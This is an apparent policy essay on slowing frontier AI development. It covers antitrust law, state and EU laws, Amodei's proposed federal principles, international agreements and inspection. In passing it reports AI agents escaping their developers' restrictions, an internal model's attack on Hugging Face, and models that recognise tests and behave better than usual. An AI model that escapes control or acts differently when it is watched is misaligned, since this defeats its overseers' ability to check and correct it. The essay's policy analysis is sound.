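Even if every company wanted to slow down and trusted its rivals to do the same, an agreement between them might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts apply this prohibition in two ways.

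Some agreements are illegal "per se", meaning a court won't consider any justification for them. Examples are price fixing and agreements between competitors solely to restrict output. For other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. If a court decided that a promise to develop AI more slowly was a plain restriction on output, the promise would probably be illegal even if there was evidence that it made people safer.

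Holland & Knight expect a court to be more lenient with companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their own development schedules than with companies that agree to slow down together. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes a more favourable view. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and promotes competition. He thinks existing law protects such an agreement as an "ancillary restraint", a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project.

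Clubic also describes a European case in which several car makers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to go beyond what the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies that agree on a minimum level of safety would face similar legal trouble if they also agreed not to exceed it.

The legal risk is real. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI six days after Amodei's September essay. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they allege that the companies agreed to slow down together and that this reduces the value of the services subscribers pay for.

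*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

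Other officials see less need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, argues that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a possible model, a 2014 government statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. By analogy, OpenAI could tell Anthropic how its agents escaped their restrictions. But the statement doesn't settle whether the two companies could agree to delay their next training runs, which is what would relieve the pressure to race.

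### Turning a published policy into a legal duty

A law can avoid the antitrust problem because companies that obey the same rule don't need an agreement with each other. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally.

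This last duty lets the state enforce a company's promise. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will stop training when AI doubles the pace of its research. If it keeps training anyway, California's attorney general can sue. Without the law, the company would mainly risk its reputation.

The developer still chooses most of what it promises. It sets its own thresholds and safeguards, and it can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a model escaping its developer's control. Faster research doesn't count unless it contributes to such harm, so a developer can comply without setting a threshold for self-improvement.

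SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because legal enforcement raises the penalty for breaking a promise. Anthropic wrote its "frontier compliance framework" for this law and kept it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi sees this as proof that a company may submit one document for the law and use another "for real". A legislature can avoid creating the incentive to promise less only by writing some of the thresholds itself.

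The penalties are small too. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.02% of the loss for a company that would lose $5 billion by pausing. The publicity from a court case might hurt more. In November, California sued OpenAI over what Attorney General Rob Bonta described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", including the attack on Hugging Face.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's SB 53 but requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California normally allows. Illinois is a third state with its own measure, SB 315. If the states' requirements differ, developers will have to track several sets of rules, which is one reason people disagree about whether a federal law should replace the state laws.

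The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate the models, protect them against theft, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which could influence whether it pauses.

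The AI Act mainly regulates products. Providers must consider the risks of developing a model that they put on the European market, but research on a model before it reaches the market is largely exempt. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the law probably would not have covered it.

| Arrangement | Who is bound | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Internal use for AI research |
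|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives' joint statements | Nobody | Nobody | Embarrassment | Mentioned, without a specific limit |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies that invite them | Evaluators the company chooses | Public criticism | Yes, as far as access allows |
| White House accord | Six companies | Each company's own auditor | Political pressure | Monitoring, but no limit |
| SB 53 | Large developers covered by California law | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, but the developer chooses the limits |
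| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers covered by New York law | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Mostly through the developer's own framework |
| EU AI Act | Providers on the European market | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Partly, and mainly for models that reach the market |

### Amodei's principles for a federal law

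Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed federal rules. In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted mandatory testing for several dangers, including automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from the same month, also proposed requiring regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each developer.

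OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, measure recursive self-improvement (RSI). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replies that the obligations OpenAI lists must be met in sequence and have prerequisites that OpenAI doesn't state. For example, METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with the method, so CAISI would need to settle on a method for measuring RSI before anyone could enforce a limit based on the result.

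By November, Amodei was asking for more than tests and reports. His second essay sets out five principles for companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises:

1. Developers assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
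3. Every frontier developer admits independent evaluators with roughly employee-like access.
4. Developers observe a waiting period before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Models that reach certain capabilities must meet matching safety and security standards.

Authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk or failed to meet the standards. This power is the largest change from existing state law. A company would no longer have the final say over whether its safeguards were good enough, including while a model is helping to build the next one.

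Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with the safety rules. Otherwise, a company might treat passing the required tests as permission to ignore a danger that the tests missed.

### Objections from both sides

Some critics think these principles would achieve too little. thezvi supports audits and risk reports but suspects that a determined company could game any report the law required. Someone also has to decide whether the report is good enough. An audit would have consequences if a regulator could block a model, but the regulator would have to be willing to defend a difficult judgement.

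Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because nobody can yet measure the risk well. He still wants the government to have this power, since he trusts companies even less to weigh public risks against their own benefits. To slow the pace, though, he prefers a cap on the computing power used for AI research to a rule based on proof of safety. A regulator could enforce a cap without first deciding whether a particular model was safe.

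Other critics want a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Under their bill, nobody would have to decide how fast companies should approach superintelligence, but regulators would have to define superintelligence and recognise when a company was close to it. A ban that applied only to the finished system might also come too late, because most of the dangerous research would already have happened.

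Critics on the opposite side say regulation would entrench the leading companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and describes their request for an antitrust exemption as a pretext for building a cartel. Compliance costs could hurt smaller companies more. An audit programme that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $20 billion, but 10% if it were $200 million.

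Amodei's principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which partly answers the objection that such rules burden smaller companies. A start-up that builds tools on someone else's model would have to do little to comply. The objection is stronger for a challenger that is spending heavily to catch up but has little revenue. Lawmakers could help such companies by funding the audits with a fee based on developers' computing power.

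How a limit on the pace of AI progress affects competition depends on its design. If every company could improve its models by only ten points a year, the leader would keep its lead because no rival could improve faster. A limit on models that push beyond the current frontier would restrain the leader first and let others close the gap. This second design is much harder to describe as protecting the leader from competition, but it would leave more companies near the dangerous frontier.

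The antitrust exemption deserves more suspicion than the principles, because it would let companies negotiate limits among themselves, whereas competitors and the public could challenge a public rule. But federal legislation may take a long time, and Trump has rejected calls for regulation. Amodei therefore wants companies to develop voluntary standards in the meantime, which again raises the antitrust problem.

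### Agreements between states

American law can't stop a company in China from continuing its research. After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the two governments agreed to keep discussing AI. A hotline could help officials tell an accident from an attack if AI agents broke into another country's systems, but it doesn't require either government to limit its companies' research.

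Amodei's September essay describes four levels of possible international agreement. The first bans especially dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons with AI, and the second requires safety assessments before release. The third limits AI's ability to improve itself, and the fourth restricts the pace of development. Amodei expects agreements on dangerous uses and safety tests to be easier to reach than a global slowdown. That seems right, because a country gives up little by banning something it doesn't want but could lose a strategic advantage by slowing its research.

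In September, a group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for more. He backed UN human rights chief Volker Türk's appeal for countries to press companies to limit their use of RSI immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. Brakel also opposed any liability shield for AI companies, as does Amodei.

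OpenAI also supports international standards, and Business Today quotes the company as writing that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI "unless and until it can be done safely". Türk's appeal would restrict research that companies are doing now, whereas OpenAI's wording doesn't cover today's partly automated research, only the fully autonomous kind that the company says isn't happening yet.

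### What inspectors could check

Each country would want to know that the other was keeping its side of an agreement. Some parts of AI development are much easier to observe than others:

| What an agreement might limit | What inspectors could examine | How a country might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Chip sales, data centres and their electricity use | Smuggle chips or hide them in smaller sites |
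| Large training runs | Whether many connected chips work on one job for weeks | Split the run up or disguise it as other work |
| Better algorithms | Research records and code, if they get access | Keep an idea secret and use it on permitted chips |
| Internal use of AI for research | Logs of what AI agents did and for whom | Keep false logs or disguise research as ordinary programming |

Computing power is the easiest to verify because it depends on large numbers of physical chips. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware verification, technology that could help check what chips are doing. Without it, an inspector could see that a data centre was busy but not whether its models were answering customers' questions or designing their successors.

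A cap on computing power also weakens as software improves. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that software efficiency triples each year. At that rate, after two years a company could do with the permitted computing power what would once have taken nine times as much. To offset this, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds every year. If AI doubled the pace of software progress, efficiency would grow ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two.

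Lifland's preferred cap would address part of this problem by covering the computing power used for both research and the final training run. Researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, so they would probably find new algorithms more slowly. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary use, which is one of the hardest things to verify.

Amodei thinks limits on computing power and on the use of AI to improve AI are easier to evade than tests of a model's behaviour. He may be right about companies that already have evaluators inside. But behavioural tests have a serious weakness between governments that distrust each other, because a country could submit one model and secretly use another. A model might also recognise the test and behave better than usual. An agreement would probably need both limits and behavioural tests, along with protection for employees who report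 cheating.

### Whether slowing down at home is enough

Lifland reads Amodei's second essay as suggesting that a domestic slowdown alone could make the risks very small. The United States could use some of its lead over China to work on safety, while export controls on advanced chips slowed China down. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if the question is whether China could go on to advance the frontier by itself.

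Without some way to slow China, a domestic slowdown can't gain more time than the United States' lead before China catches up. Suppose that lead is 12 months and both countries have been moving at the same speed. If American companies slow to half speed, China catches up after 24 months. The Americans make 12 months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain 12 months. If they stop completely, China catches up after 12 months, so they gain the same amount of time.

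If export controls cut China's speed by a quarter while American companies move at half speed, China needs 48 months to catch up and the Americans gain 24 months. If American companies also slow by only a quarter, China never catches up. This is the best case for a domestic slowdown, but it assumes that China can't get around the controls, steal models or copy American methods, and that the controls don't drive China to build a better chip industry of its own.

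Lifland thinks the American lead is far too short for the many years of safety research he expects to be necessary. He would therefore use an early pause to show China that the United States was serious and to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to compete, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

The disagreement is mainly about how hard the safety problem is. If Amodei is right that a year or two could make a large difference, domestic rules might gain enough time. If researchers need ten years, most of that time would have to come from diplomacy, even on a generous estimate of the American lead. Nobody can settle this from current evidence, because researchers don't yet know how to show that a superintelligent system would be safe.

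Domestic rules would be useful on either view. The AI Futures Project suggests that starting with them may be good, even though it has published a plan that puts an international agreement first. A government that already inspects its own companies can offer the other side working methods and show that it accepts the limits it is proposing.

Trust may be the harder problem. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), China has voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up. Export controls strengthen that suspicion, and Amodei wants to tighten them while the two governments negotiate. The controls could give China a reason to accept a deal that relaxed them, or convince it that it will be safe only if it builds the most powerful systems itself.
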